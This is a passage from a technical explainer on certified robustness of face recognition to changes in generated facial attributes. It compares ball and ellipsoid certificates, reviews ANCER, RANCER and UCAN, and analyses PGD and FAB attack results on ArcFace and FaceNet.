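If the two sides are equal, the top two names can tie. The right-hand side is the isotropic radius without its factor σ, because the noise widths are now on the left, inside Σ⁻¹.

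To certify one face, the operator follows the counting procedure of Cohen and colleagues but replaces each noisy copy with a newly generated face. Pérez and colleagues used 100 draws to pick the candidate and 10,000 to bound pA, with α = 0.001, so each certificate took 10,100 passes through both the generator and the matcher.

### The proof, by changing units

Pérez and colleagues took the result for noise of unequal widths from *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021). The result also follows in a few lines from the theorem of Cohen and colleagues.

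For fixed w and V, the function h(a) = F(w + Vᵀa) takes five attribute numbers and returns probabilities for the identities. The smoothed model at p is the average of h(p + z) over z, so it depends on the generator and its 512 dimensions only through h.

Suppose first that Σ is diagonal, with noise widths σ₁ to σ₅ for the five attributes.

1. Measure each attribute in units of its own noise width. If the pose noise has a width of 0.25, a pose change of 0.3 becomes 1.2 units.
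2. In these units the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in all five directions, so it is isotropic. The function h, rewritten in the new units, is just another base model.
3. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base model. With σ = 1, it guarantees that the winner stays the same for every change shorter than r in the new units.
4. A change δ has the length √((δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ₅/σ₅)²) in the new units. For a diagonal Σ, this is the same as √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which proves the claim.

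If Σ is not diagonal, we multiply by the matrix Σ^(−1/2) instead of doing the five divisions, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Σ only has to be positive definite, meaning that there is some noise in every direction. The argument also covers a base model that returns probabilities instead of a single name, because the half-space argument already allows the worst-case model to split a point between two names.

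For example, if the noise widths are 0.25 for pose and 0.4 for smile, and the averages are pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05, then r ≈ 1.64. The certificate covers a pose change of 0.3 together with a smile change of 0.4, because their combined length in the new units is √(1.2² + 1²) ≈ 1.56. A pose change of 0.45 on its own has a length of 1.8, which is outside the certified radius.

A certified radius means something very different in five dimensions than it does in pixel space. In the pixel example, noise with σ = 0.5 and 9,900 votes out of 10,000 gave a radius of 1.1, while a typical noisy copy lay 97 away from the photograph. In five dimensions, the same σ and votes also give a radius of 1.1, but a typical noise draw is only about 1.04 long. The certified ball now reaches about as far as a typical noise draw because the noise is no longer spread over tens of thousands of colour values that have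 little to do with Ana's appearance.

### A ball or an ellipsoid

Pérez and colleagues used two choices of Σ. The first, Σ = σ²I, gives every attribute the same noise width σ. Then δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = ‖δ‖₂²/σ², so the condition becomes ‖δ‖₂ ≤ σr, which describes a ball of radius σr in the space of the five attributes.

The second choice gives each attribute noise in proportion to its budget. It sets Σ = sM⁻¹, so the noise width for an attribute with budget ε is √s·ε. The condition becomes

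(δ₁/ε₁)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² ≤ s·r².

This allows a change of up to √s·r·ε along any single attribute, so the certified region is an ellipsoid with these half-axes. It has the same shape as the identity-preserving region, scaled by √s·r.

The table compares the two, assuming σ = 0.25 for the ball, s = 0.25 for the ellipsoid, and r = 1.645 for both, although in practice the two kinds of noise would produce different votes.

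| Attribute | Budget | Furthest certified change, ball | Furthest certified change, ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Age | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Gender | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Smile | 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The ball certifies gender changes up to twice the budget, which may already turn the face into a different person, but it covers only about half of the smile budget. The ellipsoid covers 82% of the budget for every attribute.

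Just after stating the certificate, Pérez and colleagues write that Σ = σI reduces it to the ordinary isotropic one, but the covariance should be σ²I. With Σ = σI the radius would be √σ·r, which at σ = 0.25 is 0.82 instead of 0.41, so anyone who combined the printed covariance with the usual formula σr would get the radius wrong by a factor of two at that σ. The experiments use σ²I and the matching formula, so the error seems confined to that sentence. The 2023 workshop version, *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues), repeats it.

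The other problem is that they also write σ for the factor s, so σ = 0.25 means different amounts of noise in the two experiments. In the isotropic experiment, the noise width is 0.25. In the anisotropic experiment, σ multiplies the covariance, so each noise width is √0.25 = 0.5 times the budget.

### How much noise the region can bear

Since the certified ellipsoid has the same shape as the identity-preserving region, it covers the whole region exactly when √s·r is at least 1. For a given vote, more noise makes full coverage easier but also produces stranger faces. The table lists the six values of s that Pérez and colleagues tried. The other columns, computed here from the theorem and the five-dimensional Gaussian distribution, show the vote needed to cover the region and the share of noisy faces that fall inside it.

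| s | Noise width as a share of the budget | pA needed to cover the region | Noisy faces inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 97.7% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 92.1% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 87% | 87.6% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 84.1% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 141% | 76.0% | 0.8% |
| 2.5 | 158% | 73.6% | 0.5% |

In the last column, more than 96% of the noisy faces lie outside the region at s = 1, even though the noise width for each attribute equals its budget. A single attribute stays within one standard deviation 68% of the time, but a face is inside the region only if the squared shares of all five attributes add up to at most 1.

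Most of the noisy faces in the vote therefore fall outside the region where Pérez and colleagues would vouch for the identity. A matcher that agreed perfectly with their region would return Ana for every face inside it and someone else for every face outside. At s = 0.25 it would return Ana for 45% of the noisy faces, less than half, so the algorithm would abstain. At the higher values of s it would return Ana for a much smaller share. For a certificate that covers the region at s = 1, a matcher has to return Ana for 84% of the noisy faces, even though nearly all the noisy faces may no longer look like her.

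The certificate is still valid, but this makes a failure to certify the whole region weak evidence of a fault in the matcher, because a perfect matcher, which would reject a face once it had become somebody else's, would fail too. Such a matcher would do better with less noise. With s = 0.05, almost 99.9% of the noisy faces fall inside the region, and the perfect matcher could certify about two-thirds of the way to the region's edge, ignoring sampling error.

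### A proof that inverts the wrong matrix

The appendix of the 2022 paper contains a second version of the certificate, which drops p and defines the smoothed model directly as a function of the latent code, where ĝ(w) is the average of F(w + Vᵀz). The proof treats Vᵀz as noise in the 512-dimensional latent space, with covariance VᵀΣV, and applies the result for unequal widths there. It then uses the inverse of V to convert a latent change η back into attribute changes.

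But the proposition assumes that V is "full rank and invertible", and V has 5 rows and 512 columns. Only a square matrix can have an inverse, so the assumption would require 512 attribute directions. The proposition as written therefore does not cover the five-direction case that Pérez and colleagues used.

The noise Vᵀz can move the latent code along only five directions, so it has zero width in at least 507 dimensions. Its covariance VᵀΣV is therefore not positive definite, and the theorem for unequal widths does not apply. An attacker who moved the code even slightly off the five-dimensional slice would reach codes that the noise around Ana never produces, and the votes around Ana would give no information about them.

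The conclusion survives, though. Moving the code from w to w + Vᵀδ gives

ĝ(w + Vᵀδ) = the average of F(w + Vᵀ(δ + z)) = g(w, δ),

which is the first smoothed model after a change δ. The proof by changing units applies to it directly, because that proof works with the five attribute numbers and never inverts V. It would even hold if two of the directions were the same, in which case different lists δ would simply produce the same face. Pérez and colleagues are therefore right to say that their certificate works for directions given by any matrix V. The flaw is in the second proof and leaves their certified radii untouched.

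### What other methods randomize

The face certificate builds on *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021), which applies noise to an image's geometry instead of its colour values. One version shifts every pixel by its own random amount. The certificate then covers every way of bending the image, but only by small amounts. Shifting a whole 32 by 32 image by two pixels moves 1,024 positions, for a total length of 2 × √1,024 = 64. At a length of 2, *DeformRS* could certify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images.

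The other version of *DeformRS* randomizes the few parameters of a chosen transformation, such as the angle of a rotation. With an angle drawn uniformly between −λ and λ, the certificate covers all rotations up to λ(pA − pB). Alfarra and colleagues got far better results with this version, certifying 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 39% of ImageNet images against rotations of up to 10 degrees. Giving up generality for a few meaningful parameters also makes the face certificate possible. Pérez and colleagues replaced the angle with five attribute numbers and allowed the noise widths to differ, whereas the Gaussian noise in *DeformRS* has the same width for every parameter.

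Unequal noise widths are useful whenever the parameters have different scales. Li, Weber and colleagues use them to add separate noise to brightness and contrast. Their certified region is nearly an ellipse, but changing the contrast also rescales the brightness noise, which bends the boundary.

| Method | What it randomizes | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Every colour value | A ball of pixel changes |
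| Alfarra and colleagues, first version | The position of every pixel | All small deformations |
| Alfarra and colleagues, second version | A few parameters, such as an angle | A range of those parameters |
| Li, Weber and colleagues, blur, brightness, contrast, translation | The strength of the transformation | A range of strengths |
| Li, Weber and colleagues, rotation and scaling | The colour values of many rotated or scaled copies | An interval of angles or scales |
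| Pérez and colleagues | Five attribute numbers of a generated face | A ball or ellipsoid of attribute changes |

The table has two entries for rotation because the methods assume different things about the image the system receives. In *DeformRS*, the system applies the attacker's angle and its own random angle to the original image in a single step. At a real login, the bank would receive a photograph that somebody had already rotated, and would have to rotate it again. Each rotation interpolates between pixels, so rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30. The guarantee for the single step therefore does not carry over to a photograph that is rotated twice.

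Li, Weber and colleagues deal with this by going back to pixel noise. They rotate the image to many sample angles and certify a pixel ball around each copy. They also bound how much the image can change, in pixel distance, between one sample angle and the next. If every intermediate image lies inside a certified ball, the whole interval of angles is safe. They certified 30.4% of ImageNet images against rotations of up to 30 degrees.

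For generated faces, an attacker's step Vᵀδ followed by a random step Vᵀz reaches the same latent code as the single step Vᵀ(δ + z), so there is no interpolation error to bound. This works only if the system starts from the right latent code, which a bank that receives a photograph would first have to find. Chaining pixel balls would avoid that search because it adds noise directly to the photograph, but the number of balls grows very quickly with the number of attributes. If one angle needs 100 sample points, a grid over five attributes with 100 points each needs ten billion.

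## Comparing a ball with an ellipsoid: the radius proxy

A certified ball reaches equally far in every direction, but a certified ellipsoid reaches a different distance along each attribute, so it is not obvious which is larger. Pérez and colleagues compare them by volume using the radius proxy, a measure that Eiras and colleagues introduced. An ellipsoid's radius proxy is the radius of the ball with the same volume.

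### From a volume to a radius

The volume of a ball of radius ρ in N dimensions is C·ρᴺ, where C depends only on N. Stretching a shape in one direction multiplies its volume by the stretching factor, so an ellipsoid with half-axes a₁ to a_N has the volume C·a₁a₂⋯a_N. If the two volumes are equal, then

ρ = (a₁a₂⋯a_N)^(1/N),

which is the geometric mean of the half-axes. Noise with widths σ₁ to σ_N certifies an ellipsoid with half-axes rσ₁ to rσ_N, so its radius proxy is

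ρ = r(σ₁σ₂⋯σ_N)^(1/N) = r·det(Σ)^(1/(2N)).

The determinant of a diagonal Σ is the product of the squared widths, and the 2 in the exponent undoes the squaring. The determinant formula also holds for a tilted ellipsoid. For a ball, the proxy equals the radius.

The five face budgets are 0.5, 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.02, whose fifth root is about 0.457, so a ball of radius 0.457 has the same volume as the identity-preserving region. The two shapes differ, though, and only about 57% of the ball's volume lies inside the region.

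The largest ball that fits inside the region has a radius of 0.2, the smallest budget, and fills only 1.6% of the region. The smallest ball that covers the region has a radius of 0.8, the largest budget, and 16 times the region's volume. An ellipsoid with the region's shape needs a proxy of at least 0.457 to cover it. So such an ellipsoid with a proxy of 0.5 covers every change in the region, while a ball of radius 0.5 misses any smile that uses more than 63% of its budget.

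With σ = 0.25, isotropic noise cannot certify the whole region. Even a unanimous vote over 10,000 noisy faces gives r just under 3.2, and therefore a certified radius just under 0.8.

### Four ways to measure a certificate

Besides volume, we could compare certificates by their shortest half-axes, which show how far each certificate reaches in its weakest direction, or by their longest. If we know which changes the matcher should tolerate, we can treat them as a target region and measure how much of it each certificate covers. A convenient measure is how much we have to shrink the region, evenly in all directions, to fit it inside the certificate.

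The table gives all four measures for the ball and the ellipsoid from the earlier example, with σ = 0.25 for the ball, s = 0.25 for the ellipsoid and r = 1.645 for both.

| Measure | Ball | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|
| Radius proxy | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Shortest half-axis | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Longest half-axis | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Largest copy of the identity-preserving region that fits inside | 51% of full size | 82% of full size |

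The ball does better on the first two measures and the ellipsoid on the other two. The proxy an ellipsoid needs to match a given ball can vary widely with the measure. To match a ball of radius 0.40, an ellipsoid shaped to the budgets needs a proxy of 0.40 for equal volume, 0.91 for its shortest half-axis to equal the ball's radius, and 0.23 to cover as much of the region.

Eiras and colleagues also proposed a stricter test, in which one certificate is superior to another only if it contains the other. A certificate that passes this test is clearly better, but often neither certificate contains the other. In the table, the ball extends past the ellipsoid along gender and the ellipsoid extends past the ball along smile, so neither is superior. Eiras and colleagues needed volume as well to compare such pairs.

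### Two attributes and a change of units

The proxy can rise even when the certificate covers less in the direction that matters most to an attacker. Suppose one certificate covers changes of up to 0.3 in both pose and smile, and another covers 0.2 in pose and 0.8 in smile. The proxy rises from 0.3 for the first to √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4 for the second, but the shortest half-axis falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The first certificate guarantees that an attacker who turns Ana's head by 0.25 will fail, but the second doesn't cover that change.

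The shortest half-axis also has a weakness, because it depends on the units. Suppose we measure smiles in a unit four times as large, so that the old 0.8 becomes 0.2. The first certificate becomes an ellipse that reaches 0.3 in pose and 0.075 in smile, and the second becomes a ball that reaches 0.2 in both. The second certificate now has the larger shortest half-axis, even though the faces and the guarantees have not changed.

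The ranking by proxy does not change with the units. The new unit divides every area by the same factor, so both proxies halve, to 0.15 and 0.2. A comparison by coverage also stays the same, because the target region changes along with the certificates.

Units are a problem for the face certificate because nothing in the generator makes a gender change of 0.2 equivalent to a smile change of 0.2. If Pérez and colleagues had measured each attribute in units of its budget, the identity-preserving region would have been a ball of radius 1, and the noise they call anisotropic would have been isotropic. In those units, the shortest half-axis is the same as the coverage measure. The shortest half-axis is therefore a sensible measure once the units reflect how much each attribute may change before the face belongs to someone else.

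### The case for volume and the case against

The argument for comparing by volume is that a ball cannot extend past the nearest change of decision, however far the decision stays constant in other directions. Eiras and colleagues show altered CIFAR-10 images that look almost identical to the originals and lie outside the best certified ball but inside the certified ellipsoid. The decision provably stays the same for these images, but a comparison by shortest half-axis does not count them.

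The argument against the proxy is that an attacker looks for the weakest direction and doesn't care how far the certificate reaches in others. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (Hong and Hong, 2022) therefore states its certificate for noise of unequal widths as a ball whose radius is r times the smallest width. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for its method, UCAN, but describes the volume measure as auxiliary and not a formal guarantee. This seems right, because the ellipsoid is the guarantee, and without its shape the bank cannot tell from a proxy of 0.4 whether the certificate covers any particular change to Ana's face.

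Volume is also a poor measure of how often innocent changes, such as Ana's ordinary smiles and head turns, stay inside the certificate. It weights every point in the region equally, but people smile far more often than their faces drift along the generator's gender direction. To estimate how often innocent changes stay inside, we would need to know how often each one occurs.

The proxy becomes less sensitive to a weak direction as the number of dimensions grows. Cutting one half-axis to a thousandth of its length lowers the proxy by 75% in five dimensions, but by only 0.2% in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The proxy is therefore a better summary for five facial attributes than for pixels, although halving one of the five half-axes lowers it by only 13%.

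### What 706 orders of magnitude means

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, report volumes that show how odd high dimensions can be. Their method keeps only an image's coordinates along the 450 directions in which CIFAR-10 training images vary most, adds noise to those coordinates, and classifies the image rebuilt from them. The certificate covers any change whose component in those 450 directions is shorter than R, however large the change is in the other 2,622. That region has infinite volume, so they measured only the part inside the cube of valid images.

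The median certified volume was 10⁻³¹⁷⁵, which is 706 orders of magnitude larger than the 10⁻³⁸⁸¹ for ANCER, Eiras and colleagues' method for certifying ellipsoids. On SVHN, a benchmark of photographed house numbers, the gain was 2,453 orders of magnitude with 150 directions kept.

The ratio of radius proxies is the 3,072nd root of the volume ratio. This turns the two gains into factors of about 1.7 and 6.3, which are still substantial but are the sort of improvement one might expect between two methods. The volume ratios are much larger because, in 3,072 dimensions, lengthening every half-axis by 1% multiplies the volume by more than 10¹³.

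Even the factor of 1.7 does not mean the method resists attacks 1.7 times as large. In the directions it keeps, the certified radii are similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so its weakest direction is about as weak as that of ordinary smoothing. The volumes are also a poor measure of those radii, because Pfrommer and colleagues could compute only a lower bound on the volume, and that bound is highest at a radius of at most 450/(2 × 3,072) ≈ 0.073. An image certified to 1.0 therefore gets the same lower bound as if it were certified only to 0.1.

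The extra region does include real attacks, though. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an ordinary network using only directions that carry little of the variation between images. These attacks fooled the network about as often as a standard attack did, provided they could change each colour value by about four times as much. A model that discards those directions is immune to such changes, and on CIFAR-10 discarding them lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. The larger volume therefore reflects a real benefit in this case, but the enormous volume figures are a poor guide to its size.

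### Choosing a noise shape for each image

Pérez and colleagues fixed the shape of the noise by hand, whereas ANCER searches for a good shape for each image automatically. It starts with the isotropic noise that gives the image the largest certified ball, then adjusts the noise widths in 100 small steps to increase the radius proxy. At each step, it estimates r from 100 noisy copies. Finally, it certifies the image in the usual way.

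Eiras and colleagues originally wanted the ellipsoid to contain the best isotropic ball, so that it could not gain volume by being narrower than the ball in some direction. They found this problem hard to solve, so they relaxed it. The relaxed version adds a multiple of the shortest half-axis to the quantity it maximizes, and requires every noise width to be at least as large as the isotropic one.

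The relaxed version favors ellipsoids that contain the best ball but does not guarantee containment, because wider noise can weaken the vote. Suppose the best ball uses σ = 0.5 and has r = 2, so its radius is 1. If ANCER keeps the smallest width at 0.5 and widens the others, and r drops to 1.6, the ellipsoid's shortest half-axis is 0.8, so it does not contain the ball.

In most of the ANCER experiments, the weakest direction still improved. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise, the average radius of the largest ball inside the certificate rose from 1.12 to 1.45 when ANCER replaced the best isotropic noise, and the average proxy reached 1.77. But for a network trained with MACER, the share of images classified correctly fell from 88% to 84%, and the share certified at one of the larger radii fell from 40% to 34%. These shares should not have fallen if every ellipsoid had contained its ball.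 However, ANCER sometimes abstains when two certified regions overlap, which could explain part of the loss.

ANCER's ellipsoids always line up with the coordinate axes. That can be a handicap for faces too. If a matcher tolerates Ana looking older while smiling, but not while frowning, the safe changes lie along a diagonal that an aligned ellipsoid cannot follow. Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues (2023) tilt the ellipsoid in *RANCER*. They compute how the network's loss curves around the image and use the main directions of that curvature as the ellipsoid's axes. (In *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural network certification*, Labarbarie, Hajri and Arnaudon also point out that ANCER lacks invariance.)

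On CIFAR-10, RANCER certified 48% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 43% for ANCER. Its algorithm maximizes the proxy without requiring the ellipsoid to contain the isotropic ball, so the improvement in the weakest direction was not guaranteed. But the baselines in this experiment were weak. Eiras and colleagues had certified 77% of images at the same radius with ANCER, choosing the best of several noise levels, and in the RANCER experiment the optimized isotropic noise did worse than a fixed σ at radius 0.25. RANCER also took 19.1 seconds per image, against 7.65 for ANCER, because computing the curvature is slow for thousands of pixels. With five attributes, the curvature is a 5 by 5 matrix and would be much faster to compute.

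UCAN offers three ways to choose the noise. The simplest uses a fixed pattern with less noise in the centre of the image than at its edges. The second learns one set of noise widths for a whole dataset. The third uses a small neural network to produce a separate set of widths for each image, and can also shift the centre of the noise. Hong and colleagues claim that UCAN improves certified accuracy at large radii by up to 182.6%. They rate the third way as the best, but the plain theorem covers only the first two.

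### Why noise chosen for each image breaks the theorem

The theorem requires the same noise before and after an attack, and a small example shows what can go wrong when the noise differs. Suppose an image is a single number, and f returns Ana for numbers between −1 and 1 and Ben for all others. For each image, the system picks whichever of σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 gives the larger certified radius.

| Image | σ | Winner and share of the votes | Radius | Picked |
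|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | Ana, 95% | 0.84 | yes |
| 0 | 2 | Ben, 62% | 0.60 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | Ana, 88% | 0.59 | no |
| 0.4 | 2 | Ben, 62% | 0.63 | yes |

At 0, the system returns Ana and reports that no change shorter than 0.84 can alter the answer. After a change of 0.4, it switches to the wider noise and returns Ben. Each of the four radii is correct for its own fixed σ, but the system is less robust than it reports.

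ANCER fixes this with a memory, an approach Alfarra and colleagues had earlier used for isotropic noise. The system stores every region it certifies with its answer. Any later image that falls inside a stored region must receive the stored answer, and two regions with different answers may not overlap. In the example, the system would store Ana for everything within 0.84 of 0, so it would also return Ana for the image at 0.4.

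The repair works, but the answers now depend on the order in which images arrive. If the image at 0.4 comes first, the system stores the label Ben for everything from −0.23 to 1.03. When Ana's real photograph then arrives at 0, it falls inside this region and the system calls her Ben. Pfrommer and colleagues object that such a memory keeps modifying the classifier during use, so it is unclear which classifier the certificate describes. They therefore ran ANCER without its memory in their comparison. They acknowledge that its certificates are invalid without it, but the volumes are an upper bound on what the method could achieve, so the comparison favors ANCER.

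Eiras and colleagues report that overlaps were rare enough to have almost no effect on their results. This is reassuring for a benchmark of unrelated pictures, but less so for a bank, where Ana's photographs may resemble each other and an attacker can submit altered versions.

The memory also grows with use. Every new image must be checked against all the stored regions, so the time per image rises in proportion to their number. Eiras and colleagues suggest clearing the memory whenever the model is updated, and consider ANCER best suited to offline uses where speed is not critical. RANCER also has to store the tilt of every ellipsoid, which takes 3,072 × 3,072 ≈ 9.4 million numbers for each CIFAR-10 image, whereas five facial attributes would need only 25.

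Hong and colleagues argue that UCAN needs no memory because it computes the noise only from the clean image and uses the same noise for every altered version. Their proof is valid for a model that works this way. But UCAN's prediction procedure computes the noise from whatever image it receives, and a bank under attack receives only the altered photograph. To use the noise from the proof, the bank would need the clean photograph, and then it would have no reason to examine the altered one.

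Letting the network shift the centre of the noise makes this gap more serious. Hong and Hong, who used the idea first, explain that a suitable shift can move an image from near the edge of its class towards the middle. If a noise generator moved every photograph it classified as Ana's to the middle of Ana's region, almost all the noisy copies would be matched to Ana and the certified radius would be large, but an attacker could defeat the system by fooling the generator. Hong and Hong report that the radius at which they can certify 20% of CIFAR-10 images rises from 1.10 to 2.96. Without a memory or some other repair, the larger radius is not a guarantee for a deployed system.

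The face certificate avoids this problem. Pérez and colleagues use the same five budgets for every face, so for any fixed s the attack does not change the noise.

### Why the average radius misleads

A measure that works well for one face can mislead when averaged over many. Sun and colleagues object to the average certified radius (ACR) partly because the radius grows steeply as a vote nears unanimity. Raising Ana's share of the votes from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much radius as raising another customer's share from 0% to 76%. ACR therefore rises about equally in both cases, although only the second change lets someone log in whom the matcher had always rejected.

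They also give an example in which the ranking of two models changes twice as the number of noisy copies increases. The images belong to two equally common classes. One model ignores its input and always returns the first class, while the other returns the correct class for 90% of the noisy copies of every image. With 50 noisy copies and σ = 1, the model that ignores its input has the higher ACR, 0.565 to 0.544. With 100 copies, the other model leads by 0.756 to 0.750. With 200, the model that ignores its input leads again, by 0.913 to 0.909, and it stays ahead for any larger number.

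Sun and colleagues tested whether ACR rewards neglecting hard images by designing a training method that neglects them deliberately. It discards hard images partway through training, shows the network the easiest images more often, and searches for the noise most likely to cause errors on them. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it raised ACR from 0.56 for plain noise training to 0.76, slightly above the best earlier method, but lowered the share of images classified correctly from 68.7% to 59.3%. They warn that a face recognition model could likewise reach a high ACR while never learning some difficult faces.

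The earlier methods' gains at large radii are real. Even the method that neglects hard images raised the share certified at radius 1 from 23.7% to 38.9%, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress. But ACR is an average, so a user cannot see from it that the gains came with losses on other images. Sun and colleagues examined ten conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that adapted the base model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of them relied on ACR without showing an improvement at every radius.

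They recommend reporting either certified accuracy at each radius, using the best σ for that radius, or the whole distribution of pA over the test images. The distribution is especially useful for ellipsoids, because anyone who knows pA and the noise widths can compute all four measures.

An average radius proxy has the same fault as ACR, and it also averages over directions. Suppose one matcher recognizes all ten people in a test and certifies each to a proxy of 0.40, using noise shaped to the budgets. Another recognizes only five but certifies each of them to 0.90. The second matcher has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.40, even though it fails to recognize half the people. But it covers the identity-preserving region for the five it recognizes, while the first matcher covers it for nobody.

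On a graph of certified accuracy, the height at radius 0 is the share of people recognized. The share both recognized and certified over the whole identity-preserving region is the height at 0.457 for ellipsoids shaped to the budgets, and at 0.8 for balls. Comparing the two graphs at the same radius therefore compares volumes, not coverage of the identity-preserving region.

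## What the face recognition experiment found and what follows from it

Pérez and colleagues tested their method on three openly available matchers. They attacked each one by changing pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses, then computed certificates against the same kinds of change. The attacks often succeeded, and the certificates were small. Pérez and colleagues concluded from the small certificates that stronger attacks could fool the matchers, but this does not follow. The certificates were also smaller on average with shaped noise than with equal noise, though this comparison depends on measuring them by volume.

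### Three matchers and a gallery of generated faces

One matcher was ArcFace. The other two were FaceNet models, an older design, one trained on the CASIA-WebFace photo collection and the other on VGGFace2. Pérez and colleagues used all three off the shelf, without training them on noisy faces.

The gallery contained 100,000 faces generated with StyleGAN, one image per identity. Pérez and colleagues attacked 5,000 of these faces and certified 500. The task was a closed search, so an attack succeeded when the matcher ranked another enrolled face above the original.

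The experiment used one image per identity, so the unaltered probe and the template are the same picture, and their cosine similarity is exactly 1. At a real login, Ana's new photograph might score 0.62 against her template and 0.55 against Ben's, and a small change could reverse the order. The experiment therefore probably makes the matchers look more robust than they would be with two different photographs of each person.

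### Attacks inside the identity-preserving region

The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches a fixed region for the most damaging change. Here the region was the ellipsoid set by the five budgets. PGD starts at a random point in the ellipsoid and repeatedly adjusts the five attribute numbers in the direction that raises the matcher's error fastest. If a step leaves the ellipsoid, PGD moves back to the nearest point on the surface. Pérez and colleagues ran ten steps from each of ten starting points for every face.

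They also used the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision, even if that change lies outside the region. The table gives the size of FAB's changes on a scale where the edge of the region is at 1.

| Matcher | Faces PGD fooled, of 5,000 | Faces still recognized under PGD | FAB successes inside the region | Average size of FAB's changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
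| ArcFace | 753 | 84.9% | 3 | 3.17 |
| FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace | 1,154 | 76.9% | 10 | 2.68 |
| FaceNet, VGGFace2 | 1,449 | 71.0% | 13 | 2.44 |

Each PGD success is an altered face that changes the matcher's decision, so it proves that the distance from the original face to the nearest change of decision is at most 1. It does not always prove a fault in the matcher, because some of the altered faces no longer looked like the same person.

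With more computation, the attack would have succeeded on more faces. In a separate test on ArcFace, one step from one starting point left 99.2% of faces recognized. Ten steps from ten starting points left 84.5%, close to the main result, and twenty of each left 83.0%. That last increase stopped the matcher from recognizing about 75 more faces out of 5,000, so the attack had still not found every weak face.

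Pérez and colleagues also varied the size of the region, because they had set its budgets by eye. With every budget cut to a quarter, ArcFace still failed on 1.7% of faces. With every budget multiplied by eight, it recognized only 4.1%, fewer than either FaceNet model, though it was the most robust of the three at the original size. A face changed by eight times its budget may well belong to somebody else, in which case the matcher should return a different name, so this reversal does not count against ArcFace.

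When Pérez and colleagues attacked the same 5,000 faces but increased the gallery from 5,000 enrolled identities to a million, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%. A larger gallery has more identities that an attacked face can be mistaken for. The percentages are rough figures for all three matchers together, and the matchers differed. With 100,000 identities, ArcFace was still at 84.9%, while one FaceNet model was already at 71.0%. Varying the number of attacked faces from 1,000 to 20,000 in the same gallery made almost no difference, so 5,000 was a large enough sample.

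### Why eyeglasses came first

For each successful attack, Pérez and colleagues computed how much of the total change was in each attribute, in units of that attribute's budget. They ranked the attributes by this amount and tested whether adjacent attributes differed significantly. Eyeglasses ranked first for all three matchers, followed by pose and age in either order, then smile and gender last.

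They then repeated the attack with only one attribute allowed to change. The table gives the percentage of faces fooled.

| Attribute changed | ArcFace | FaceNet, CASIA-WebFace | FaceNet, VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 4.4 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Age | 1.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Pose | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Smile | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Gender | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| All five | 15.1 | 23.1 | 29.0 |

The success rates of the five single-attribute attacks on ArcFace add up to 6.2%, while changing all five attributes together succeeded 15.1% of the time. So more than half of ArcFace's failures came from combinations, such as glasses with a slight turn of the head, which testing one attribute at a time would have missed.

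The ranking also depends on the budgets. Suppose that within the region, the matcher's error rises at a constant rate gᵢ for each unit of attribute i. The most damaging change on the surface of the ellipsoid then has δᵢ proportional to εᵢ²gᵢ, so the squared share of the budget that goes to attribute i is proportional to

δᵢ²/εᵢ² ∝ εᵢ²gᵢ².

If the matcher were equally sensitive to smile and gender, the attack would change smile (0.8/0.2)² = 16 times as much as gender by this measure. Gender may therefore rank low partly because its budget is small. Pérez and colleagues call it a pleasant finding that they saw no evidence of constrained changes in smile or gender fooling matchers, but the attack had little room to change gender. The result for smile is more convincing, because smile ranked low despite having the largest budget. Eyeglasses ranking first is also convincing, because eyeglasses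 had the same budget, 0.5, as pose and age.

Pérez and colleagues point out that people also struggle to recognize someone who has just started or stopped wearing glasses. They suggest that an operator could store photographs of each person with and without glasses, or ask everyone to take their glasses off. Ana's bank could easily store both photographs, but an impostor would then need to resemble only one of the two.

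### FAB missed most of the weak faces

FAB found a change that fooled the matcher for all 5,000 faces, but the change was rarely small. For ArcFace, it found changes inside the region for only 3 faces, whereas PGD had found them for 753. FAB looks for the smallest change, so it should have found one inside the region for all 753 of those faces. The changes it found were therefore too large for at least 750 of them. PGD had fooled ArcFace on about 85 faces even with the budgets cut to a quarter.

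The average of 3.17 therefore overstates ArcFace's robustness. It is only the average size of the changes that this attack happened to find, and doesn't show that a change to a typical face must be about three times the size of the region before ArcFace fails.

FAB probably missed so many because it tried to turn each face into one of only ten others in the gallery. Considering all 100,000 enrolled identities would have taken too long. Tests on ArcFace support this explanation. The average change fell from 22.1 with five steps, one target and one starting point to 2.6 with twenty targets and twenty starting points. Running more steps barely helped. Pérez and colleagues suspect that their adapted version takes poor steps and suggest redesigning it for face recognition.

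Both attacks rank the three matchers in the same order, so the order is better supported than the distances.

### The certificates, and how to choose among noise levels

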